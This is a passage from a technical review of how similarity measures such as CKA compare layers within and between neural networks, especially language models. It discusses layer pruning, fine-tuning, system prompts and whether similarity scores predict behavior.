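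Phang and colleagues inferred that the top layers contribute little to the task. To check, they sent the classifier token's vector from an intermediate layer directly to the output step. On Yelp reviews, RoBERTa scored 96.1 with all its layers and 95.5 when they removed the top four without further training. ELECTRA mostly lacked blocks of similar layers, and its performance collapsed when they removed almost any number of top layers. Skipping lower layers was riskier. In RoBERTa, removing more than two consecutive middle layers greatly reduced performance on two entailment tasks, and removing only the first layer had a similar effect on some tasks.

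The heatmaps and the removals agree well, but only for one token and one task at a time. A model that sorts reviews into positive and negative may have little left to do once it has separated the two groups. That separation could also dominate the CKA of every later layer, hiding smaller changes. A base model chooses among thousands of possible next tokens, so its late layers may have more to do.

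### A few images behind a block

The cause of such blocks is clearer in image networks. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained residual networks of many widths and depths and computed debiased CKA between all their layers. Wide or deep networks developed a large block of similar layers, mostly in the later stages. Narrower networks also developed one when they had less training data, so a network's size relative to its data seems to matter more than its absolute size. The block also appeared in networks without residual connections, so the running sum that those connections carry between layers can't be the only cause.

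Inside the block, the first principal component accounted for a large share of each layer's variance and stayed nearly the same from layer to layer. As that share approaches 1 in two layers, CKA approaches the squared cosine between their first components, $\langle u_X^1,u_Y^1\rangle^2$. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the first component from the activations, the block almost disappeared from the heatmap.

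*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traces the first principal component behind the block of similar layers to a small set of images. Most images had small values along this component, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. In one 164-layer network these dominant images had blue backgrounds, while in a copy trained from another seed they had white ones. Leaving out the most dominant 10 percent of images eliminated the block in all three copies examined, and in one copy 1 percent was enough. Penalizing any first component with more than 20 percent of the variance during training also prevented the block, without reducing accuracy.

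Layers inside the block were very similar within each network but very different between networks trained with different seeds. The late layers of two language models could show the same pattern, with high CKA within each model and low CKA between them, if different texts dominated in each model.

Nguyen and colleagues tested only image networks and left language models to further work. When every token has its own row, massive activations at a few tokens could have the same effect as the dominant images. They are a less likely cause of the blocks in RoBERTa and ALBERT, where every row came from the same kind of token. Recomputing those blocks without the first component, and then without the most extreme texts, would be a direct test.

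### Removing the layers that look redundant

If a layer barely changes its input, it should be possible to remove the layer and connect its neighbors. Men and colleagues rank layers by Block Influence, which is one minus the average cosine similarity between a layer's input and output, and delete those with the lowest scores. In Llama-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B, the layers that did the least harm when removed individually were mostly in the middle and later parts of the network.

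Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, remove a run of $n$ consecutive layers at once. They measure how far the run turns the last token's vector:

$$d=\frac1\pi\arccos\frac{x^{(\ell)}\cdot x^{(\ell+n)}}{\|x^{(\ell)}\|\,\|x^{(\ell+n)}\|}$$

This angular distance is 0 for vectors in the same direction and 0.5 for vectors at right angles. Gromov and colleagues averaged it over 10,000 web texts, removed the run of layers with the smallest distance, and then "healed" the model with a little more training. They tested seven models with 32 to 80 layers. The smallest distances were generally between deep layers, although the Qwen models also had some similar shallow layers.

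After healing, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed nearly flat until the share of layers removed reached 45 to 55 percent in the Llama-2 models, 35 percent in Mistral-7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and about 20 percent in the Qwen models. Beyond those points it dropped abruptly to the level of guessing.

However, multiple-choice tests fail to detect much of the damage from removing layers. When Men and colleagues removed 27 percent of Llama-2-7B without further training, MMLU accuracy fell only from 45.4 to 44.0 percent, but the score on a summarization test fell from 19.4 to 0.7. In a version of the model with less precise weights, the same removal raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 8.0 to 40.8 but left MMLU accuracy unchanged. In Gromov and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-70B began to lose accuracy on school mathematics and commonsense completion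 as soon as they removed any layers.

Gromov and colleagues also tried removing the deepest layers except the last, without measuring similarity. Before healing, this did much worse than choosing layers by angular distance, but after healing it did almost as well. Angular distance therefore helps to find a run of layers whose removal leaves neighbors that fit together, but a little training can repair a bad fit.

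### Why the final layer is an exception

Runs of consecutive layers that included the last layer had the largest or nearly the largest angular distances in most of Gromov and colleagues' models. Men and colleagues found which part of the last layer matters by removing pieces of it from Llama-2-7B and measuring perplexity on 100 samples from books.

| Removed from Llama-2-7B | Perplexity |
|---|---|
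| Nothing | 7.60 |
| Attention step of the last layer | 7.65 |
| Feed-forward step of the last layer | 12.35 |
| The entire last layer | 13.37 |

They suggest that the last feed-forward step functions together with the output matrix to pick a token. Some pruning methods have a fixed rule that protects the end of the network. *Prune&Comp* (2025) describes one that always keeps the first four and last two layers, because removing them causes severe losses.

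The exception also limits where similarity between models can drop suddenly. The arccosine of linear CKA obeys the triangle inequality, unlike one minus CKA. Suppose two models have a CKA of 0.80 at one layer, and in each model that layer has a CKA of 0.999 with the next. The CKA between the two models at the next layer must then be at least 0.74. Small changes could still add up to a slow decline over many layers, but a sudden drop requires a large change between adjacent layers in at least one of the models. The final layer is an obvious candidate for such a change, which fits the weaker form of late divergence.

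### Whether removal bears out the score

*Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) notes that studies of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and other language models often find the most redundancy in middle-to-late layers. But several of those studies ranked layers by cosine similarity, and newer tests suggest that cosine similarity is a poor guide to which layers a model can do without.

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, removed layers one at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo models and measured accuracy on ten datasets. They excluded the first two and last two layers, which clearly matter. Among the remaining 28, layers that changed their input more tended to cause larger losses when removed, but the correlation was only 0.46 for Pythia, 0.23 for Mistral and 0.15 for OLMo. Cosine similarity suggested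 that OLMo's layer 16 was dispensable, but removing it cut accuracy by 66 percent on average.

Hinostroza and colleagues prove that the size of a layer's change to its input can be an arbitrarily poor guide to the layer's importance. For any set of distinct texts with known answers, they construct a transformer that gets every answer right, but gets every answer wrong if the layer that changes its input least is removed. Later layers amplify that layer's tiny change, while other layers make large changes in dimensions that don't affect the answer. An update 1 percent as long as the input vector leaves a cosine similarity of 0.99995 between the layer's input and output, whether or not later layers depend on that update.

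CKA can mislead in the same way. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) used it to choose which one of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers to remove. Garcia also made the choice with a second test, which swapped pairs of layers and measured how much the predictions changed. CKA selected layer 7 and the swap test selected layer 17, neither of which is a late layer. Removing layer 7 raised perplexity by 9.6 percent, compared with only 2.5 percent for layer 17.

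Which layers look redundant also depends on what the shortened model is for. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, removed seven or nine layers from three models with 8 billion parameters. When they chose layers to preserve prediction of web text, they mostly removed continuous runs of middle-to-late layers. When they chose layers to preserve answers to commonsense questions, they removed layers scattered through the network. With seven layers removed using the simplest selection method, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.2 to 14.7 under the first criterion and to 110 under the second.

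One result in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) contradicts the claim that late layers are redundant. It comes from removing single layers from two 80-layer models, one with the usual pre-norm design. Apart from the first layer, the deeper the layer, the more its removal raised perplexity. Men and colleagues also removed single layers, but from 7-billion-parameter models, and found roughly the reverse, so depth or training may change the pattern.

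Late layers can be highly similar and still useful if they work largely in parallel. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) finds that computations in the second half of a network depend very little on one another, yet nearly all layers matter for predicting the next token. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also finds underused depth across several sizes of Qwen-2.5, though it describes its measures as somewhat unstable. If each late layer adds its own small correction to the same prediction, the layers' outputs will look alike, and removing one layer will make the model's predictions only slightly worse.

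## How fine-tuning and the choice of inputs affect late layers

A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so any difference between their late layers must come from the extra training. Several studies report such a difference, but its size depends heavily on the input text used to compare the two models.

### Where fine-tuning changes the activations

Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) found that fine-tuning affected later layers more than earlier ones. They also found that lower layers were more alike across architectures than higher ones.

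*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on six datasets, updating all its weights. Two datasets involved classifying reviews, two answering questions about a passage, and two translating English into French. Training sets ranged from 9,900 to 36,000 examples. The researchers computed CKA between the original and fine-tuned models at every layer, using the vectors of individual tokens.

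For every model and task, the largest changes occurred in roughly the last tenth of the network. In the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, that is only the last layer or two. The paper describes the changes as "in the order of 0.7 to 0.9", which could mean either that CKA fell to those values, a moderate change, or that it fell by that much, an almost complete change.

Massive activations could produce this pattern in Llama-2-7B, where they shrink only in the last two layers. Both versions probably have them in the same dimensions, since they start from the same weights. If the rows include the first token, it could keep CKA near 1 until those layers, even if fine-tuning had changed the representations of all the other tokens. Recomputing CKA without the first token would show how much of the late change remains.

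Even a real change in late activations doesn't mean that fine-tuning changed the late weights most. Each layer also receives the altered output of earlier layers, so a small early change can grow as it passes through later ones.

### One pair of models on two kinds of text

Wolfram and Schein compared the base version of Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version, again using mutual k-NN on last-token vectors. On web text, the heatmap had a strong diagonal at all depths. On prompts from IFEval, a test of how well models follow explicit instructions, similarity was much lower in the later layers. They present these results only as heatmaps, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

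The models, index and choice of token were the same in both comparisons, so the drop must come from the text. Wolfram and Schein suggest that instruction tuning mainly targets functions in the later layers, while early layers continue to parse the input as before. They also mention that Google may have trained only the later layers. If so, the two versions would have identical early weights and identical nearest neighbors at those layers, which would be easy to check.

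The last token may also have a different role in the two kinds of text. The base and tuned models probably predict a similar continuation at the end of a web page, but at the end of an instruction, the base model may predict another sentence of instructions while the tuned model predicts the first word of an answer. The late layers could then differ at that token but remain similar at earlier tokens. Averaging over all the tokens of the same IFEval prompts would test this.

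This result doesn't show that instruction tuning makes models from different developers less alike, because tuning could move them away from their base versions in the same direction, as fine-tuning did with translation models on English text.

### Source and target text in translation models

Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, studied why averaging the weights of separately fine-tuned translation models often fails. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 36 layers, on eight tasks: translating Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu to and from English. Each task had between 4.95 and 10.1 million sentence pairs.

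To compare the resulting models, they put an instruction, a source sentence and its correct translation into one sequence. They averaged the token vectors separately over the source sentence and the translation, then computed linear CKA for each. The source vectors can't depend on the translation, because the model processes the sequence from left to right.

The table gives the range of scores across the four languages. "Tuned and tuned" is each model's average similarity to the other three models that translate in the same direction.

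| Text | Base and tuned, layer 35 | Base and tuned, layer 36 | Tuned and tuned, layer 35 | Tuned and tuned, layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English source | 0.78–0.80 | 0.59–0.61 | 0.98 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Indian-language translation | 0.85–0.88 | 0.15–0.29 | 0.69–0.89 | 0.10–0.25 |
| Indian-language source | 0.61–0.75 | 0.43–0.55 | 0.64–0.87 | 0.43–0.62 |
| English translation | 0.89–0.93 | 0.69–0.82 | 0.92–0.97 | 0.78–0.89 |

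On English source sentences, each tuned model had a CKA of only about 0.6 with the base model at layer 36, but at least 0.95 with the other tuned models. Fine-tuning had changed their final layers considerably and in nearly the same way. On the translations that followed, the tuned models' representations at that layer had almost no similarity to one another.

The similarity scores for translations depend on the language. When the models translated into English, the final layers of the base and tuned models stayed fairly similar on the translation and differed more on the source. The position of the text also seems to matter, because the layers were less similar on Indian-language text when it was the translation than when it was the source. However, the two directions used different tuned models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position.

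The collapse in similarity happens almost entirely between layers 35 and 36. At layer 35, the base and tuned models were more similar on the Indian-language translations than on the English source. This change fits the view that models diverge only just before computing vocabulary scores, but it could also partly be an artifact of the final normalization. Gain and colleagues number the outputs from 0 to 36. In the widely used Transformers library, output 36 comes after the final normalization and output 35 before it. If they took the vectors from that library's standard output, the results for layers 35 and 36 come from different stages of processing. But normalization alone can't easily explain why the tuned models still agreed on English source text, because the model applies the same step to every token.

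The comparison between tuned models is also weaker because the inputs change along with the model in the paper's formula. If the formula is taken literally, the Hindi model read Hindi translations and the Tamil model read Tamil ones, so only the English source would be the same text in both. The comparison with the base model is more reliable because both versions process the same language pair, and its scores on Indian-language translations are nearly as low as those between tuned models.

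Small samples inflate ordinary CKA, so they can't explain these low scores. But Gain and colleagues trained every model with the same random seed. A second Hindi model trained from another seed would show how much the final layer varies when the target language stays the same.

The paper's averages over groups of layers also seem inconsistent with its scores for individual layers. For English source text, the average CKA between tuned models over layers 28 to 36 is 0.83, even though the last three layers all score at least 0.95. Layers 28 to 33 would have to average about 0.76, after an average of 0.972 over layers 12 to 27. The paper describes no such dip and recovery, so the group averages and the individual scores may come from different calculations.

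Another measure in the same study gave nearly the opposite result. For each feed-forward neuron, Gain and colleagues calculated the share of tokens on which it was active. They then compared the models' lists of shares by cosine similarity, which was typically above 0.98 in the middle and upper layers, even on translations. Both results can be true because two models can use a neuron equally often but on different sentences, and CKA depends on which sentences are similar. The cosine also tends to be high because shares can't be negative. Two unrelated lists of shares spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a cosine of about 0.75.

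### Changing only the system prompt

A system prompt is a set of instructions placed before a user's message, such as "You are a helpful assistant." In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) varied the system prompt while keeping the model and the user's query the same. They tested 17 instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 20 system prompts and 100 queries. At each layer, they computed linear CKA between the activation matrices with and without the system prompt, using one row per token, and averaged the results over the queries.

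A layer counted as affected if its average CKA was below 0.95. Preambles affected one of 28 layers (3.6 percent) in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and 22 of 32 (68.8 percent) in OLMo-2-7B. Model size alone doesn't explain the range, since preambles affected 64.2 percent of layers in Llama-3.1-70B but only 20.1 percent in Qwen-2.5-72B.

The share of layers affected also depended on the type of instruction. In the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, preambles that assigned a persona affected 50.3 percent of layers on average, and those that set an output format affected 44.5 percent. Safety instructions affected only 7.3 percent, not significantly more than the 4.9 percent for minimal preambles such as "You are an AI".

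Usama and Chang also found where CKA dropped most steeply from one layer to the next. This was after 94 percent of the depth in Phi-3.5, Gemma-2, OLMo-2 and the Qwen models below 72 billion parameters, but before 6 percent in Mistral-7B and InternLM-2.5-7B. A change of context therefore doesn't always act mainly on late layers. Even in OLMo-2, where the steepest drop is near the end, most layers had already fallen below the threshold. Usama and Chang used the Transformers library, so the final normalization may also have contributed to the drops near the output.

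The 0.95 threshold is reasonable but arbitrary. Under identical prompts, a split-half comparison gave a mean CKA of 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. The threshold is therefore about 16 standard deviations below the mean. The paper's figure of 300 is wrong, but 16 is still a wide margin. Varying the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 barely changed the ranking of the models.

A preamble can affect activations even when CKA stays above the threshold. If it added the same vector to every token of the query, subtracting the column means would remove that vector and CKA would be exactly 1. Usama and Chang found that a simple classifier could identify the type of preamble from the change in activations with at least 85 percent accuracy at every layer, including layers where CKA had hardly changed. Short queries also inflate CKA. With 25 tokens and an effective dimension of 100, even unrelated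 activations would have a CKA of 0.80.

Usama and Chang's main claim about safety is that restrictive safety instructions and a preamble that removed all restrictions use nearly identical computational pathways. They base this on the two CKA profiles, which had an average correlation of 0.997 across layers. But the correlation shows only that CKA rises and falls at the same layers. Two preambles could change the same layer by similar amounts in opposite directions and still have identical profiles.

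It is also somewhat unclear which tokens the paper compared, because it doesn't explain how it matched them. A preamble makes the input longer, so the rows can match only if the comparison is limited to tokens that occur in both versions, such as those of the query.

### Whether the inputs or the measurements explain the differences

Any similarity score depends on the inputs, because an index uses only activations. These studies support the stronger claim that the same two models can have similar late layers on one set of texts and dissimilar late layers on another. If so, late-layer similarity depends on both the models and the inputs.

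A change of index can't explain the best evidence that the choice of inputs affects late layers, because Wolfram and Schein used mutual k-NN for both web text and instructions, and Gain and colleagues used linear CKA for both source and translation. Their results also agree, although mutual k-NN is a local index and linear CKA is a global one. In the system-prompt study, CKA and Procrustes correlated at 0.99, so Procrustes would have led to much the same conclusions.

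CKA's correlation with direct cosine similarity was only 0.03 in that study. Usama and Chang expected this and treated cosine as a negative control. But cosine is a valid measure here, because both sets of activations come from one model and share its axes. A few outlier dimensions may have dominated the cosine values, as they did in the models that Timkey and van Schijndel tested.

The choice of token is harder to rule out, especially for results based on the last token. In Wolfram and Schein's experiment with random strings, early and late layers agreed across models largely because they grouped strings with the same ending, which the middle layers did not do. The result may therefore reflect how those layers respond to the last few characters more than how they process unusual text.

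Wolfram and Schein also gave English book passages to one model and German translations of the same passages to another. Similarity was lower than when both models read the same language, but a weak diagonal remained. The middle layers of the two models resembled each other more than they resembled early or late layers. The last tokens were different words, so matching endings are less likely to explain the remaining similarity.

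Gain and colleagues averaged over every token in a sentence, so a single unusual ending can't account for the contrast they found. None of these studies recomputed CKA without outlier dimensions, so the contrast could still come from an outlier dimension that responds differently to English and Indian-language text.

The system-prompt study supports the claim less directly because it compares a model with itself on different inputs. Its results do limit how much a preamble could change the similarity between two models. The arccosine of CKA obeys the triangle inequality, so two models can't move far apart if neither moves far from its own prompt-free activations. The limit is loose, however. If two models that share a tokenizer have a CKA of 0.80 without a preamble, and each has a CKA of 0.95 between its activations with and without one, then the CKA between the two models with the preamble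 could be anywhere from 0.29 to almost 1.

It is not yet known whether this happens between separately trained models. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that late-layer CKA was lower on problems most models solved than on problems most failed, which suggests that it can. One could test this directly by giving the same web pages and instructions to the base and instruction-tuned versions of two model families, then comparing both last-token and averaged vectors. If similarity between the families fell only for the tuned versions on instructions, and only at the last token, the models would differ mainly in how they begin their answers.

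## Whether dissimilar late layers compute different things

Usama and Chang interpret the low CKA between models' later layers as a sign that the models reason differently. A similarity score alone can't support that interpretation, because the index compares only activations, not the weights that use them. Two models' predictions can match or differ whether their final layers are very different or nearly identical.

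### How the output matrix can ignore a large change

Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and the final layer has two dimensions. The output matrix sets A's score to the first coordinate and B's score to the negative of that coordinate, so the second coordinate doesn't affect the prediction. Layer $X$ from the four-input example, with columns $x_1$ and $x_2$, then predicts A for inputs 1 and 2 and B for inputs 3 and 4.

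Replacing $x_2$ with $10x_3$ changes the activations greatly but leaves the predictions the same. The opposite can also happen. If the layer instead starts with the columns $0.1x_1$ and $x_2$, replacing $0.1x_1$ with $0.1x_3$ hardly changes the activations, but inputs 2 and 4 now get the other token.

| Change to the final layer | Linear CKA, old and new layer | Squared Procrustes distance | Predictions that change |
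|---|---|---|---|
| Large, in the dimension without effect | 0.007 | 1.86 | 0 of 4 |
| Small, in the dimension that sets the scores | 0.9999 | 0.02 | 2 of 4 |

Both indices correctly reflect the size of each change, which here is the opposite of its effect on the predictions.

In a real output matrix, few directions are likely to have no effect at all on the token scores, because a model like Llama-3.1-8B has far more vocabulary tokens than dimensions. But some directions have very little effect, and turning scores into probabilities cancels any change that raises every token's score equally. In OPT-13B, for example, Macocco and colleagues zeroed the outlier dimensions of the last layer with almost no loss of accuracy.

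### Scores that change while the function stays the same

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) gives a general version of the first case. Suppose two layers are identical along $k$ independent directions, but one has very large noise in many other dimensions. With $P$ inputs, linear CKA falls to roughly $\sqrt{k/P}$ or less. For 10 directions and 1,000 inputs that is 0.1, about the chance level for two such layers, so the score no longer reflects the identical part.

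Moving a single input can have a similar effect. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari et al. (2023) studied ways to change CKA while keeping a network's behavior nearly the same. According to Klabunde and colleagues' survey, moving one input in one of two identical representations brought CKA close to zero but left the classes just as easy to separate.

Linear CKA between a layer and a copy with one input moved can be low because the moved input comes to dominate the copy's variance. If that input started at the average squared distance from the mean, linear CKA approaches $\sqrt D/(n-1)$ as it moves farther away, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $D$ is the effective dimension of the original layer. With 1,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 100, this is 0.01. A classifier that got every input right before the move still does if the input moved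 directly away from the boundary between the classes.

Davari et al. could also set the CKA scores of several layers to values chosen in advance while barely changing the network's behavior. Because they manipulated the scores deliberately, their result shows that misleading scores are possible, but not that ordinary training produces them.

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), language models trained with low CKA as part of the objective reached low CKA with each other, but their outputs remained very similar. CKA also stayed high between their gradients for next-token prediction, which describe how the prediction error responds to small changes. The same objective did change the gradients in image classifiers. The paper concludes that a difference in function has to be measured in the model's outputs.

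Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out mathematically how much freedom a network has. They study a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step. If $x$ is an input, written as a column, the hidden layer is $W_1x$ and the output is

$$\hat y=W_2W_1x=(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x$$

for any invertible matrix $Q$. Because $Q$ can stretch the hidden layer as well as rotate it, CKA and RSA can change while the output stays the same. The hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, as long as the output weights cancel them.

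This leaves enough freedom that Braun and colleagues could arrange the hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant without changing any output. They did something similar with a nonlinear network that recognizes handwritten digits, arranging its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

Networks with the same hidden layer can also compute different functions, because their output weights can differ. When Braun and colleagues let networks drift at random among equally good solutions, the RSA similarity between them rose and fell unpredictably, whether or not they computed the same function.

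### Whether the indices track behavior in practice

To be useful for questions about behavior, a similarity index should respond to changes that affect what a model does and not to changes that don't. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt call these properties sensitivity and specificity, and test CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA for both.

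The specificity test compared copies of BERT-base trained from different seeds, assuming that a new seed changes little of importance. Under projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 of one copy was farther from layer 7 of another copy than from any other layer of its own network. CKA did better, placing the other copy's layer 7 closer than layers 4 and 10 of the same network. Procrustes distance could tell layers apart only if they were four or five layers away from each other.

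To test sensitivity, they removed principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until an index measured a larger difference than a new random seed causes. They also trained a linear probe to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the remaining components. On the full layer, the probe was 80 percent accurate, and chance is 50 percent.

| Index | Components removed before the index detects it | Probe accuracy at that point |
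|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Two final layers can therefore have a high CKA even when the probe's advantage over guessing is less than half as large on one as on the other. However, the probe measures what can be extracted from the layer, and BERT's own predictions may not depend on the same components.

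Ding and colleagues then asked how well each index predicts differences in behavior. They ranked the representations in a set by their distance from the best-performing one and compared this ranking with the differences in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| What varied between the BERT models or layers | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
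|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe on film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and number of components removed | Probe on film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading word overlap (HANS) | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Stress test on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Stress test on numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

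The high correlations in the first row are weaker evidence than they look that the indices track behavior. Probe accuracy changes with depth, so any index that falls steadily as layers get farther apart would also produce high correlations, even if it had nothing to do with behavior.

HANS includes sentence pairs such as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", where one sentence has the same words as the other but does not follow from it. Accuracy on HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent among models that did about equally well on ordinary sentences. The similarity indices, computed only from activations on the ordinary sentences, partly predicted these differences.

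For models that also had different pretraining seeds, the correlations were close to useless. Ding and colleagues suggest this may be because accuracy varied less on those stress tests, or because two sources of variation are harder to handle at once. Comparisons between model families involve many more sources of variation.

*ReSi* evaluates 24 similarity measures, almost always on the last layer. The language models are BERT, ALBERT and SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned to classify film reviews or to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two of its six tests compare similarity with differences in accuracy and in individual outputs. Three check whether a measure can group models by how they were trained: on randomized labels, on texts with an artificial clue to the label, or on altered texts. The sixth checks whether nearby layers score as more similar than distant ones.

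CKA had the best typical rank across the language tests. It was followed by distance correlation, which correlates centered tables of the distances between inputs. But CKA came only eighth on image models and eleventh on networks that process graphs, and a good rank among 24 measures doesn't imply a good score. These are the results for BERT on film reviews, with 1 as the best possible value in every column:

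| Measure | Accuracy difference | Output difference | Random labels | Artificial clues | Altered texts | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Distance correlation | −0.10 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Procrustes distance | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| k-NN Jaccard | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
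| Projection-weighted CCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Most of these measures correlated moderately with differences in individual outputs but hardly at all with differences in accuracy. This makes sense because two models can be equally accurate but make mistakes on different texts. For output differences in language models, *ReSi* recommends distance correlation. Projection-weighted CCA was the best of three indices in Ding and colleagues' HANS test, but here its correlation with output differences had the wrong sign.

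The models in the two prediction tests differed only in their training seeds. The correlation of about 0.5 is encouraging, but it may not hold between Llama and Gemma. Measuring outputs directly may also be better for questions about behavior. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026), linear CKA distinguished a layer reset to its starting weights from one given new random weights, but it predicted the resulting test accuracy less well than Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares probability distributions.

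### Running one model's activations through another

Another way to compare two layers is to test whether one can replace the other. Model stitching feeds the output of one model's early layers into the later layers of a second model, usually through a simple trained map, and measures how much performance drops. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) applied both stitching and CKA to language models in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*.

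Brown and colleagues' clearest result is about late layers. From 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned with different seeds, they took the ten best and ten worst performers on the word-overlap part of HANS. The better group used syntax to some extent, while the worse group relied on shared words. They stitched the copies together without any map, since copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model have the same axes.

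Joining them at early layers cost almost nothing. When more than 75 percent of the layers came from the first model, joining models from different groups reduced accuracy considerably, but joining models from the same group still did not. CKA separated the two groups over the same range of layers. (The paper's text has CKA between the groups exceeding CKA within them, which fits its conclusion only if the values are dissimilarities.)

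This is good evidence that a difference in late layers can reflect a difference in strategy. But the HANS scores had already revealed the two strategies, and CKA showed only where in the network they separated. The models also started from the same pretrained weights, so there were few other reasons for their late layers to differ.

Brown and colleagues used stitching to join small language models that had different nonlinear functions, GeLU and SoLU, in their feed-forward steps. Feeding GeLU activations into a SoLU model raised the loss less than doing the reverse, possibly because the GeLU layers contain more useful information. CKA can't detect this asymmetry because it gives the same score in both directions.

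CKA can also be low without any obvious difference in ability. Brown and colleagues compared Pythia models of several sizes, whose performance improves fairly steadily with size. Pythia-2.8B had unusually low CKA in its intermediate layers with every other model of at least 1 billion parameters, perhaps because its architecture departs from the family's usual pattern. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) finds that CKA can also differ considerably from similarity measured by stitching in image models.

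Cárdenas Piepereit tried a harder kind of replacement between separately trained models. He trained a small network to convert a middle-layer vector from one model into the corresponding vector of another. On 20 new questions, the converted vector was closest to the correct question's vector 45 to 50 percent of the time for three pairs of left-to-right models, compared with 5 percent by chance.

He then replaced the second model's own vector at the end of the prompt "Answer:" with a converted vector and had the model generate 25 tokens. He tested whether the text resembled the original question more than it resembled the other 19. As a control, he inserted the vector of a different question.

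| Source and target | Converted vector matches the right question | Generated text matches, right vector | Generated text matches, wrong vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

Similarity between the models did not predict which transfer would work. Even the successful pair usually produced related text rather than an answer. For example, it responded to a question about the square of 9 by calculating a triangle's area.

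The positive result is also fragile. It consists of 7 successes in 30 trials, with a corrected p-value of 0.047, and the trials weren't fully independent because they were three runs of each of ten questions. Nor do the two failures prove that Mistral computes something different. Replacing one vector leaves the rest of the prompt's activations in place, and the models' reduced numerical precision may have interfered. The experiment also used middle layers, where a vector still has to pass through half the network before it affects a word.

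### What a similarity score still describes

One could reply that similarity indices are meant to describe how a layer organizes its inputs, not to predict behavior, and that this organization is worth knowing even if the model's output depends on only part of it. Harvey and colleagues make this precise by interpreting linear CKA as a measure of how well readouts of many possible properties agree, whether or not the model uses any of them. Someone who wants to search texts by their activations or train a probe may care more about this organization than about the model's next-token predictions.

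Behavior is also hard to measure completely. Ding and colleagues point out that a few tests can miss differences that an index detects. For example, tests on ordinary sentences would have missed the differences in the BERT models that failed on HANS.

Braun and colleagues explain why organization and function may still be linked in practice. Small random errors in a linear network's weights increase its expected loss, and this increase grows with the sum of the squared sizes of the hidden activations and the output weights. The solutions that minimize this increase differ only by a rotation or reflection, so the training data fully determine how similar any two inputs are in the hidden layer. RSA between such networks therefore reflects the function they compute. Robustness to noisy inputs and good performance on new data don't have this effect.

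If language model training favors solutions of this kind, for example by penalizing large weights, high similarity between models would be more than a coincidence. But the proof covers only networks with two linear layers, and nobody has established how close the late layers of a large transformer come to such a solution.

### Whether late divergence means different reasoning

Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. They trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied the probe to another model. The probe was right 66 percent of the time, only about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. They also removed the directions most useful for predicting correctness. Removing them changed 1.5 percent of answers on the five problems that all 14 models had solved, and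 5.5 percent on the 224 that at least ten had solved. They conclude that models share this information but make little use of it.

The same argument weakens Usama and Chang's interpretation of the late drop in CKA. If models can share directions that hardly affect their answers, they can also differ in such directions. Usama and Chang did not remove the directions in which the late layers differ, so it is unknown how many answers depend on those directions.

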